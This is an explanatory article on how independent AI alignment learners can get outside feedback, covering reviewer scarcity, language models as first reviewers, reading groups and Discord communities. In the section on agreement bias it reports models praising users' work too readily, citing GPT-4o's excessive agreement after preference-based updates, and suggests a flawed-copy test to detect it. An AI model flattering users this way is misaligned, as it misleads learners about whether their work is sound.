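# How unaffiliated learners of AI alignment get outside feedback on their work

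## What outside feedback supplies and why it is scarce

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to check that they are doing it. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes policy and security. Few people do it for a living. They work at AI companies, non-profits, universities and a few government institutes, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 people in non-technical roles. Many more people want to join them, and plenty start alone because courses, papers, code and many models are free online. An unaffiliated learner is someone who studies or attempts alignment research without a supervisor, an employer or a programme in the field. These learners can get most of what a doctoral student has, but they lack someone who reads their work and responds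 to it.

The forum post *How to find AI alignment researchers to collaborate with?* describes a typical case. The poster was a professional AI researcher who could work on alignment only as a hobby. They had ideas they had not seen in any alignment paper, but no time to write them up for conferences, which they considered a full-time job in itself. They wrote that it seemed "perverse" to be unable to get proper feedback for that reason. A reply recommended an online introductory course, partly for its large Slack group, but the coursework had already started. Someone with a finished small experiment, say three weeks of evenings with a small open model and a graph that seems to show something, would have just as much trouble getting feedback.

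Unaffiliated learners need to know, among other things, whether their work is correct. It may have a bug, lack a control, or claim more than the data support. A patient learner can catch many of these errors alone, but not the kinds they have never heard of.

Learners also need feedback on whether their question was worth asking, which is harder to judge from outside the field. Someone may have already answered it, or the answer may not matter to anyone. Researchers call this kind of judgment research taste. John Teichman of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He concluded that taste, the ability to spot promising directions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance, is perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate and the most elusive. In *My research process* (2025), the interpretability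 researcher Neel Nanda explains that taste develops slowly because it takes months to find out whether a project was a good choice, so learners get few data points. He says a mentor is the best source of more.

Without that judgement, a learner can lose most of a year. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, a software developer who moved into alignment describes spending 453 hours over ten to twelve months on one risky project. A workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the resulting paper, but the developer still considers the project a mistake because the later months added little to what the team could have published much earlier. The developer advises starting with projects of one or two months that senior researchers or the community have approved.

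Learners also need to know how they compare with other people entering the field, to help them decide whether to apply for opportunities, keep going, or leave a job. Friends and former professors are poor guides here. Teichman's interviewees gave a lot of weight to evaluations from known safety researchers but little to ordinary academic references, reasoning that every professor calls their students brilliant. A supervisor in another discipline also lacks the basis for comparison that a reader gets from seeing fifty newcomers' projects.

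### Critique, verdict and calibration

A critique is a set of comments on what is right or wrong in a piece of work, and why. A verdict is a yes, a no, a score, or silence, without reasons.

For checking whether work is correct, only a critique is much use. A learner who hears "no" still has to find the error, and one who hears "yes" can't tell whether the reader checked the analysis or just liked the graph. A bare verdict on whether a question is worth asking can be enough to act on if it comes from someone who knows the literature. For example, "I wouldn't spend three months on this" may save the learner that time. Reasons are still useful because they carry over to the next project. Verdicts are most useful for comparing work with other submissions, since an acceptance or score usually comes from someone who saw them all. Even careful comments on a single experiment don't provide that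 comparison. These verdicts are noisy, though, and silence is the least informative response because it often means that nobody opened the message.

Calibration is correcting one's estimate of one's own ability or work by comparing it with outside judgements. This requires having an estimate first, which is why Nanda suggests predicting a mentor's answers before hearing them. *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher, describes similar predictions about two papers. The researcher gave an economics paper, well outside their own area, a 65% chance of acceptance, but the journal rejected it. They gave an AI security paper that had taken eight months a 70% chance of rejection, but the workshop accepted it. The post treats both forecasts as clearly wrong.

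That is too strong. A forecaster whose percentages were exactly right would still see both papers get the less likely verdict about one time in ten (0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105). Two verdicts are not much to calibrate on, and at eight months a paper, this researcher would wait years for a decent sample. Smaller, more frequent judgements would let the researcher calibrate faster, even if they came from less thorough readers.

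### Five properties of a channel

A channel is any route by which a learner's work reaches someone outside who may judge it. An email to a stranger is one, and so is a fellowship application. Five properties settle most of what a learner would want to know about a channel:

- Reply rate: the share of requests for feedback that get any answer from a person.
- Delay: how long the answer takes.
- Depth: anything from a bare verdict, through a remark or two, up to a critique that goes into the method line by line.
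- Expertise of the reader: how well they know the particular problem, and how many comparable pieces of work they have seen.
- Cost: the hours the learner spends to put one request in front of one reader, beyond what the research itself would have taken.

Expertise is the part of outside feedback that people disagree about. *Leaky pipeline* estimates that explaining one's thinking to an invested collaborator supplies about 80% of the calibration that a mentor would, though this is one person's guess from one project. The estimate is plausible for checking correctness, since a collaborator can catch many errors without being an expert, but much less plausible for judging whether a question is worth pursuing, since two newcomers can easily both be unaware of what the field has already tried.

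Reply rate, usefulness and cost combine in one line:

expected value per hour = reply rate × value of a reply ÷ hours spent

In an invented example, a learner spends four hours writing up a plan. One reader in five answers, one answer in four changes the plan, and a changed plan saves 200 hours of work, which is less than half the time the developer above put into a single project. An answer then saves 50 hours on average, and the write-up saves 0.2 × 50 ÷ 4 = 2.5 hours for each hour spent on it. The depth and expertise of an answer affect how many hours it saves. Delay does too, because the learner usually keeps working while waiting. The 453-hour project took up roughly 40 hours a month, so a warning to stop would have saved about 40 fewer hours for each month it was delayed.

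Hours are a convenient but imperfect unit. They work better for measuring the value of catching errors and dead-end questions than the value of comparison with others, which may lead to a decision about a whole career. People also value an hour differently. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a calculator for the related problem of whether to apply, lets users set their own hourly rate. Someone who earns £50 an hour but enjoys filling in applications at the weekend might enter £5, while an unemployed person who hates it might enter £200. The same feedback channel can therefore be worth the time for one of them but not the other.

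The formula may also help explain why readers get so many requests. Most of the four hours went into the document, and sending it to another person takes perhaps half an hour. Asking five readers instead of one raises the chance of at least one answer from 20% to 67%. Even if the learner gets nothing from any answer after the first, the return more than doubles, to about 5.6 hours per hour spent. Every learner can make this calculation, and readers make their own about whether answering is worth their time.

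### The shortage of readers

Teichman's interviewees said the field has plenty of junior talent but too few senior people to supervise it. More money does not fix this quickly, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality of mentoring drops. Organisations respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision, and they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's endorsement. Newcomers therefore need senior researchers' attention both to improve and to get hired.

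This evidence is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Teichman calls his findings a synthesis of impressions, and MATS runs the kind of programme that the findings recommend. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field up to late April 2026, reaches the same conclusion about senior researchers. But it relies heavily on Teichman's report and acknowledges its dependence on MATS and a few other prolific sources, so it adds only limited independent support.

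The growth figures support the same conclusion, however, and come from more sources. The *Talent Constraints* review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. That is three or four graduates for each of the estimated 600 technical workers in the field in 2025. These graduates are only the applicants who were accepted, and acceptance rates are often below 3%.

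Applicants have multiplied much faster than the people who could read their work. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The technical workforce doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, which is growth of about 26% a year. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS gives a similar rate, 25% a year, for growth in working research talent. If MATS is even roughly representative, there are now roughly ten times as many applicants per working researcher as there were three years earlier. Some of that rise must come from the same people applying more often, and an application is not a request for feedback, so the tenfold figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

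According to Kidd, however, applications from would-be mentors are growing too, by 1.5 times a year. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme, so some senior researchers are evidently willing to mentor. Kidd himself, unlike Teichman, names training programmes and founders as the primary constraints. MATS may lack room for the mentors it rejects, or it may not rate their judgement or research agendas highly enough; we can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone. This matters to an unaffiliated learner, because a researcher MATS had no room for might still be a good reader of a three-page plan.

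The people whose feedback is most sought after have other demands on their time. A MATS cohort in 2026 placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, based on figures in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so mentoring there is close to one-to-one. Fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. Over three months, that comes to at least twelve hours per fellow. A mentor could instead use those twelve hours to give 72 strangers ten minutes each. Few would, understandably, because they can watch a fellow improve, while most of the strangers will never write again.

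So busy readers triage, quickly sorting requests to decide which to answer. Strangers are at a disadvantage before anyone has looked at their work. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his team Dovetail, told Transformer that when an unknown person applies, his reaction is "Well, now I have to vet you." He can skip that step with someone he already knows. The field's growth may be making this disadvantage worse. A commenter under Kidd's post, whom Kidd credits with long experience of selection processes, argues that when a field attracts many people and then rejects them, they have a reason to game its filters, which makes every way of evaluating newcomers noisier. Kidd replied that he had not felt much pressure of that kind at MATS. If the commenter is right, readers will trust strangers less each year, including those doing good work.

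A reader who decides to answer can realistically be expected to spend about ten minutes. In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn (2022) recommends writing a plan of two or three pages before starting and sending it to more senior people, with modest expectations. He suggests finding out whether they think the project is worthwhile and feasible for someone working independently. At an ordinary reading speed of 200 to 300 words a minute, the plan takes about five minutes to read. The remaining time is enough for a short answer to that question and a sentence or two of critique, but not for opening the code.

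Almost everything a learner needs, except outside feedback, can expand to meet demand. Course materials can be copied for free, computing power can be bought, and AI tools now write much of the code. If anything, these tools raise the demand for judgement. Teichman's interviewees found that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it. The interviewees also expected taste to matter more as junior execution work declines. Feedback is harder to expand because a senior reader takes years to train and can help only one person at a time. Hobbhahn warns that time is wasted when a learner sends a plan too early and gets back comments they could have made unaided, or sends it too late, perhaps after months of work on something that was never going to succeed.

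## AI models as first reviewers

For most learners, the first outside feedback now probably comes from a large language model (LLM). A model answers every request, usually within minutes, and will go through a method or code line by line. Once the plan is written up, a model's review adds perhaps half an hour, most of it spent reading the answer. If one review in forty led to a change that saved 200 hours, each review would save five hours on average. A model can also catch obvious problems first, so that a senior researcher doesn't spend ten minutes pointing out a missing baseline.

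AI models may lack the expertise to review alignment work. A learner needs to know how well models recognise both bad experiments and pointless ones.

### Agreement with paid experts

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes their evaluations. In *Just Ask the Model* (2026), Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues gave 45 of these papers to GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. The model got the same rubric as the experts and one attempt per paper. The experts and the model rated each paper from 0 to 100 relative to all serious recent research in its area, first overall and then on six narrower criteria.

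The main comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Pairs of experts had a correlation of 0.43, or 0.38 in a second calculation. GPT-5 Pro reached 0.52 with the experts' average, but an average is less noisy than one person's rating, which raises the model's score. After correcting for this, Klotzbücher and colleagues got 0.44. The model's ratings therefore matched an expert's about as well as a second expert's did, although with so few papers the uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for the 0.52 is 0.26 to 0.70).

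GPT-5 Pro gave an average score of 80.6 out of 100, compared with 74.2 from the experts. It also scored very good and very bad papers closer to the middle than the experts did. A learner who gets 80 from such a model has received about its average score.

Written criticism matters more to a learner than scores do. GPT-5.2 Pro, a later model, listed the most important problems in each of 14 papers. On some papers it found nearly everything the experts had raised, but on others it missed central concerns or raised ones no expert had mentioned. It also decided which of its own points matched the experts', so the overlap may be overstated.

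A newcomer's write-up of a three-week experiment also differs from a professional economist's working paper. Some of the working papers date from 2017, so the model's training data may have included them or discussions of them, whereas nobody has discussed the learner's experiment.

### Judging safety proposals

The test closest to a learner's situation is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measures whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. A model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

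The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. Fable 5's score could be due to chance, because the test had only 92 pairs. If 19 people flipped a coin for each pair, the best of them would score about 60% on average.

There is some evidence that Fable 5's result was more than luck. Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. Both gains come from the same 92 pairs, though, so they are not independent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. The advances that made models so much better at mathematics and coding have not obviously helped with this task.

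Fable 5 did much worse on pairs in which both proposals answered the same research question. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Under the rubric, raters were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway, and their accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points when the question was hidden. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but a learner who begins by explaining a project's aim could easily get a review of how well the plan serves that aim, when they wanted to know whether the aim was any good.

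The human figure of 77% applies to pairs selected because somebody had a strong view. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which is about as long as a busy reader is likely to spend on a stranger's plan. Baig and colleagues found that in 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. More often, the two expected different results from a technique, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. One senior person's quick opinion of a research direction is therefore weaker evidence than a nervous learner is likely to assume.

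### Checking work and choosing directions

This evidence suggests that models are good at checking work (spotting errors and missing controls, and finding earlier work) but bad at judging whether a direction is worth pursuing. Two studies of models as researchers fit that division. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had a separate coding agent run the experiments, so that success depended on designing experiments and interpreting the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts using less than half the computing time, though its true advantage could be as small as 1.15 times.

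In the political science paper *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked models to propose studies. Graders then compared the proposals blind with condensed papers by the political economist James Snyder. They usually preferred the research designs from models released in 2026, but mostly still preferred Snyder's research questions.

A model that can design a sound experiment can presumably recognise an unsound one, but neither study tested that. TASTE doesn't isolate direction either, because its researchers scored whole proposals, including the methods. The Unjournal data do separate the two, and they show no clear gap:

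| Criterion | Rank correlation between two experts | Rank correlation between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.43 |

The right-hand column makes the model look better than it is, for the reason given earlier, so its figures are best compared with one another. GPT-5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well on whether a paper mattered as on whether its claims were sound. The experts, however, agreed with each other moderately about methods and hardly at all about importance.

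Judging direction is difficult partly because there is no stable answer for a model to match. The human graders in Hall and Myers did not consistently agree about which questions were better, and individual scientists are not very consistent with themselves either. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings, and a change of less than 4.4 points on a ten-point scale could have been noise. *TastyBench* (2025) avoided opinions by asking models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of taste.

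The evidence for a sharp difference in skill is therefore thin. A better reason to treat the two kinds of comment differently is that a learner can verify one of them. If a model objects that some test examples leaked into the training data, the learner can look. If it names an earlier paper with the same result, the learner can find the paper, or find that it doesn't exist. A checker that is wrong half the time is still useful here, because each false alarm takes only a few minutes or an extra run to rule out. A learner can't check a comment like "This direction isn't promising" in the same way, so its value depends entirely on how reliable the source is, and the measured reliability of models on safety proposals is close to chance.

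### Agreement bias

Agreement bias is a model's tendency to approve of whatever the user shows it. Developers train models partly on people's preferences, and people like approval. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that learned to agree with users excessively after updates based on such preferences.

Praise is informative only if good work gets it more often than bad work does. Suppose 30 out of 100 drafts are sound, and an AI model praises 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones. It would praise about 85 drafts, of which 28 or 29 would be sound, so praise would raise a learner's estimate that their draft is sound only from 30% to 34%. If the model praised every draft, the estimate would stay at 30%. Criticism from the same model would be much more informative, since only about 10% of the drafts it criticised would be sound.

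The Unjournal scores were inflated but still informative, because GPT-5 Pro ranked the papers in roughly the same order as the experts did. However, it was using a formal rubric and wasn't responding to an author who hoped for good news. Learners who chat with a model about their own project have neither safeguard unless they build it into the request.

### Asking for the review

It is better to ask a model for feedback in a fresh session than in a conversation that has been running for days. The long conversation is full of the learner's hopes for the project, and the model may have suggested half the design. In a fresh session, the learner can present the draft as an anonymous submission and ask for the strongest objection, for example, "Which flaw would most justify rejecting this paper, and what could its author run to find out whether you are right?" The second question gives the learner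 a way to check the model's opinion.

Klotzbücher and colleagues used similar precautions. They told the model to ignore the authors' identities and institutions, and to write about 1,000 words on the paper's problems before giving any score. They did not compare results with and without these instructions, so the effect of each one is unknown.

Asking a model for the strongest objection also has a drawback, because the model will produce one even for flawless work. Receiving an objection is therefore no evidence of a flaw, and its content is useful only after the learner has checked it.

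Running the request several times shows which objections recur. An objection that appears in four runs out of five is a good place to start, though one that appears only once may still be correct. Because runs of the same model share blind spots, they aren't independent reviews, and it helps to do some with a model from another company. Anyone comparing two project ideas can also ask again with the order reversed, since swapping two proposals in Baig and colleagues' tests shifted models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models in those tests also focused on the question they were given, so it helps to leave the explanation of why the project matters out of at least one run.

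The learner should then make the changes in their own words, not least because some forums restrict AI-written text.

### The flawed-copy test

A learner can measure agreement bias by submitting both the original work and a deliberately damaged copy. Suppose the learner claims that adding a particular pattern to a model's internal activity makes its answers more honest. The write-up includes a control in which a random pattern of the same size has no such effect. Without that control, any disturbance might explain the result. The learner deletes the control from a copy, leaves the conclusion unchanged, and submits each version in five fresh sessions with the same request.

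A learner can test an AI reviewer by giving it the original write-up and a copy with the controls removed. Equal praise for both versions, or a complaint about missing controls in both, is uninformative. If the model objects to missing controls only in the damaged copy, the lack of that objection to the original is some evidence that its controls are adequate. Five successes out of five are encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that catches this flaw only 55% of the time would still get all five right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

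The test is limited because learners can plant only errors they already know about. A friend can help by planting a flaw without revealing it.

A variant of the test partly checks whether a model can judge a research direction. The learner writes a plan for a study that a well-known paper has already done, presents it as new, and asks the model whether to spend three months on it. If the model recommends going ahead without mentioning the paper, its encouragement about the learner's real plan should count for little.

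## Reading groups and local AI safety groups

Peers are the easiest human readers for a learner to find. When group members take turns reviewing each other's work, nearly every draft gets feedback because everyone wants it in return. But peers have limited expertise, and many AI safety groups never review members' work.

### Groups that admit outsiders

Facilitated online courses suit learners who know nobody in the field. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. About eight participants discuss the readings with an expert in two-hour Zoom meetings. BlueDot tries to find each applicant a group that fits their stated availability.

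The course covers readings, not participants' research. Its graduates get priority for BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, in which each participant spends 25 hours on a project. Participants meet an expert in groups of about eight for an hour a week to discuss their progress. That leaves seven or eight minutes per project, but the expert sees each project again the following week. People who would rather not apply can run a course themselves with a few friends. BlueDot lets anyone use its curricula without permission, according to Landes in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*.

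Independent paper groups require less commitment. The AI Safety Evals Reading Group meets online most weeks, and anyone can sign up through its schedule, suggest a paper or volunteer to present one. The group was still active in late October 2026, and its schedule is now called BlueDot Evals Reading Group. Some university labs run reading groups that are just as open. Anyone can join the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab's *AI Safety Readings*, held on Monday afternoons Copenhagen time, by sending an email.

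Student groups often accept non-students. In autumn 2025, 29 of the 150 applicants to Georgia Tech's introductory technical course were not students, according to the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. The group accepted 13 of them, or 45%, compared with 37% of the students. But only three non-students applied in spring, and the organisers now favour in-person cohorts because online participants are harder to retain. Columbia University's alignment club, CAIAC, held its summer 2026 paper club off campus partly so that outsiders could come.

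City groups and shared offices are the least structured settings for feedback, and what a learner gets from them depends mostly on who else turns up. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC* offers free desks for the day and invites people to get feedback on their work over lunch. In Singapore, members gave brief talks on unfinished projects at the *AI Safety Research Exchange*, and the organisers contacted anyone who volunteered on the registration form. Trajectory Labs gives more than 30 people 24-hour access to an office in Toronto.

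AISafety.com has a map of over 100 in-person communities, which Robertson announced in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*. The site's directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, also covers online groups and rates how active each one is. A "very active" group may only read papers, so learners who want feedback can ask an organiser when a member last presented unfinished work.

### A session on a member's own draft

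Suppose five people meet for an hour to discuss one member's experiment. As in the earlier example, that member claims that adding a particular pattern to a model's internal activity makes its answers more honest.

Two days before the meeting, the author circulates a two-page draft, the main graph, and the decision that depends on the answer, such as whether to spend another month on the project. The author also privately writes down the objections they expect. The other four members each spend half an hour on the draft and send the organiser their objections before seeing anyone else's. This prevents a confident member from setting the agenda and lets the organiser see how many people found the same problem independently.

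At the meeting, a reader first explains the claim and the evidence for it in their own words while the author listens. This takes two minutes and exposes misreadings, which even experienced researchers make. The readers then go through their objections. The author answers factual questions but doesn't defend the work, because defending it uses up the hour and discourages further objections.

Someone other than the author writes each objection in a shared document, next to a check that could settle it. For example, a reader might suspect that the pattern just makes answers shorter, and that short answers contain fewer false statements. The check is to compare answers of equal length, which needs no new runs. In the last ten minutes, the author chooses which checks to do and says when they will report back.

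The author leaves with that list and can check how many of the objections they predicted. If they predicted most of them, they already review their own work fairly well. If not, they should show people drafts earlier.

In a group of five that reviews one draft a week, each member gets a turn every five weeks. Over that time, besides writing their own draft, each member spends five hours in meetings and two hours reading the others' drafts, and receives four written critiques. Five weeks is a long wait for feedback on a doubtful plan, so the group may want to review short plans ahead of their turn.

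A talk is a poor substitute for circulating the draft. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, invited outsiders to present their work at hour-long meetings, with 40 minutes for the talk and short questions and the rest for longer questions and discussion. This format suits an audience that hasn't read the work, but it leaves only 20 minutes for serious objections.

### Sessions on published papers

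Most groups spend their time on published papers. At the *AISafety.com Reading Group*, the host summarises a paper for about 20 minutes, then members discuss it and choose the next one. Learners see what a good control looks like and which objections other people raise. Sometimes they can hear an author respond. Authors presented at nine of the Evals group's 30 sessions between January and early August 2026. At one of them, a critic presented his case against a well-known graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and the group went back to the original paper a week later.

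Discussing published papers doesn't tell learners what is wrong with their own work. Published papers also usually lack the crude mistakes that a newcomer's draft is most likely to contain. Members can still get some sense of how good their judgment is if they write down their objections to a paper before checking them. Several machine-learning conferences publish their reviews, so a group can compare its objections with the reviewers'. If an author is coming to a meeting, the group can send its objections ahead and ask which ones are right.

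### How well peers judge

Most research on peer assessment comes from classrooms. *Peer assessment in the digital age* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) combined studies published since 1999 and found an average correlation of 0.63 between peers' and teachers' ratings. If the scores follow a bell curve, a peer and a teacher would agree about 72% of the time on which of two pieces of work is better. But a correlation doesn't measure whether peers rate everyone too generously.

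Agreement was higher in graduate courses, when participation was voluntary, and when raters gave their names, wrote comments as well as scores, or helped develop the criteria. A group of adult learners can arrange nearly all of these conditions. But the studies being compared also differed in other ways, so copying the conditions may not produce the same agreement.

Peer comments also improve work. *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing* combined 24 studies and found that students who exchanged feedback improved by 0.91 standard deviations more than students who got none, enough to lift an average student above about 82% of that group. The advantage over students who assessed their own work was only 0.33 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 63% of them. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reviewing a draft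 against criteria, which a learner can do alone. It is unclear whether peer or teacher feedback is better (the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.44 to 1.36). In science and engineering courses, *A meta-analysis of the effect of peer feedback on academic achievement* (2022) found an average effect of 0.42 across 75 studies.

People give better feedback when they have some structure to follow. Hornstein, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Peer-Feedback Process Through Instructional Support*, compared peer feedback with and without aids such as guiding questions, rubrics and training. Across 32 studies, helping people give feedback improved the quality of their comments by 0.72 standard deviations and improved how well recipients used those comments, for instance in revisions, by 0.69. One of two tests for publication bias was positive, so the true effects may be smaller.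 Generic prompts improved comments about as much as prompts tailored to the subject (0.70 and 0.75), so a group with no expert to write tailored prompts could use generic ones.

The reviewers also benefit. Yu and Schunn (2023) found that students' learning was more closely associated with giving feedback than with receiving it, so the seven hours in the example are partly study time.

Coursework is only partly like research. Students reviewing each other have usually just done the same assignment, and their teacher knows what a good answer looks like. In a group of independent learners, one person may be working on honesty and another on detecting sabotage, and nobody knows the right answer to either. The classroom results probably apply best to spotting unclear writing, missing steps and claims the data don't support. They provide little evidence about whether peers can tell if a question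 is worth asking.

*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers asked volunteers, mostly master's and junior PhD students at five top American universities, to review one of 19 real papers. Of the 134 who did, 52 wrote reviews that every evaluator thought excellent, and these 52 then reviewed for the conference. Senior reviewers rated the novices' conference reviews at 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.08 for the main pool of about 3,000 reviewers. The novices' reviews were also two-thirds longer, although the novices rated their own expertise lower.

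Some novices can criticise real research as usefully as established reviewers do. But Stelmakh and colleagues excluded 61% of the novices who submitted a review, and senior reviewers rated the reviews' quality, which is not quite the same as checking whether each objection was right. The novices also had a senior researcher to consult. Many of their first reviews were about the authors instead of the paper, and the organisers had to ask for corrections. All the mentoring took only about half the effort of one senior reviewer's job. Learners choosing partners could copy the selection step by reviewing the same paper and comparing the results before they commit to reading each other's drafts.

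### Evaluations of AI safety groups

AI safety groups report attendance, satisfaction and career moves far more often than whether participants' research improved. *Better Futures Fellowship*, for example, reports an average recommendation score of 8.97 out of 10 across 11 rounds of AI safety courses, but participants could give a course that score even if nobody had criticised a draft of theirs.

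Organisers at Georgia Tech suggested project ideas, sorted people into teams and mentored them, but they expect only two of the six projects to lead to something publishable, and those two took far longer than planned. The main cause was that both organisers and participants lacked time. The organisers also closed their self-study groups, which offered mentoring on request, after only two of about 40 participants stayed involved. Another group, which had no mentors, did worse. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that nobody there completed an optional project over reading break and that two people came to a small hackathon, though it was scheduled for the week before final exams.

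Regular contact may matter more than the format. Two Georgia Tech organisers met one researcher to hear about his work and kept talking to him, and he later got into MATS. The organisers picked this case as a success story, so it shows only that such conversations can help. A fixed weekly slot still seems likely to help a learner more than an open offer of help.

### Shared blind spots

Members who learned from the same materials have the same gaps. For example, a draft might report that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, separates true statements from false ones 95% of the time, and conclude that the model relies on this information when it answers. The accuracy shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, the author would have to change the activity and see whether the answers change. Five people whose course covered probes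 but not this kind of intervention could all approve the draft, leaving the author reasonably but wrongly reassured.

A group of readers catches fewer flaws when its members all have the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose each reader catches 30% of the flaws in a draft. If every flaw were equally easy to spot and the readers worked independently, five of them would catch 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Now suppose the readers are newcomers who each catch 60% of the flaws they know to look for, but these are only half of the flaws, and none of them knows about the other half. Each reader still catches 30% overall, but the five together catch just under 50%. A sixth newcomer would add less than half a percentage point. Adding an expert who catches 60% of both kinds instead would bring the total to about 80%.

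Discussion can make a group's answers worse, because people tend to be more confident in the popular answer, whether or not it is correct. Koriat (2012) argued that two heads can be substantially worse than one when most people get a question wrong. In *When two heads are better than one*, Koriat (2015) explains that in such cases the people who answer wrongly are also more confident, so a group that follows its most confident members amplifies the error. This work used questions with two possible answers, which are much simpler than a research draft. Still, a group that agrees quickly and completely has some reason to ask an outsider.

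An outsider can give a group feedback without attending every week. *AI Safety × Philosophy*, an online discussion group, adds optional sessions with researchers to its regular meetings of six or seven people. A working group could save its unresolved objections and invite someone once a month to go through them. Experienced members can also help newcomers. In a comment under *Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building*, a University of Chicago organiser describes having experienced organisers manage newcomers' projects. These projects usually still need an outside mentor, but they take little of the mentor's time.

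Senior reviewers are no help in spotting assumptions that their whole community shares. In *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8, a Carnegie Mellon student, describes realising at a 2026 workshop for university groups how much of a bubble his campus was. He also came away thinking that the AI safety community pays too little attention to dangers other than superintelligent AI. A statistician or a security engineer with no stake in alignment might catch errors that everyone in the field overlooks.

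A fixed list of questions is the cheapest remedy, because it prompts members to look for problems they wouldn't have thought of. For an experiment, it might be:

- What is the claim in one sentence, and which result supports it?
- What duller explanation would produce the same graph, and which control rules it out?
- How much does the result change when the author repeats the run?
- What is the closest earlier work, and who in the group has read it?
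- What result would have made the author drop the claim?

A group's list of questions for reviewing drafts covers only what its writer knew. If a senior researcher has ten minutes to give, adding two questions to the list is a better use of that time than reviewing one draft, because the group can use the questions on every later draft.

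## Discord and Slack communities as informal review

A reading group whose members all took the same course can take its unresolved questions to a much larger group on Discord or Slack. These chat services host shared spaces, called servers on Discord and workspaces on Slack, with separate channels for different topics. The biggest ones on AI safety have thousands of members, so someone there probably knows, for example, why a probe's accuracy doesn't show what a model relies on, but that person may not be online or willing to answer.

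### Communities open to strangers

EleutherAI, a research collective, began on Discord in July 2020 as an attempt to build a public equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues' *EleutherAI* (2022), its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone can join the server and read nearly every channel, including those where teams run their projects. EleutherAI still works mainly through the server, and its safety research now covers deception, sycophancy and safeguards for models that anyone can download.

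EleutherAI's Discord server has more than 200 members active each month, according to its *Building the Global Research Community*. In 2023 a commenter under *Creating a Discord server for mechanistic interpretability* counted over 22,000 members, so a question reaches far fewer people than the member list suggests. The *Eleuther FAQ* advises newcomers to read the rules, look around, and then introduce themselves or message the leader of a project they like. It also warns that the server is not really a place to learn the basics and directs beginners to friendlier servers.

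The Mech Interp Discord is more welcoming to beginners. It covers mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how neural networks compute their answers. The founder set it up for people who had failed to get into AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts newcomers into research teams, but still wanted small projects to work on.

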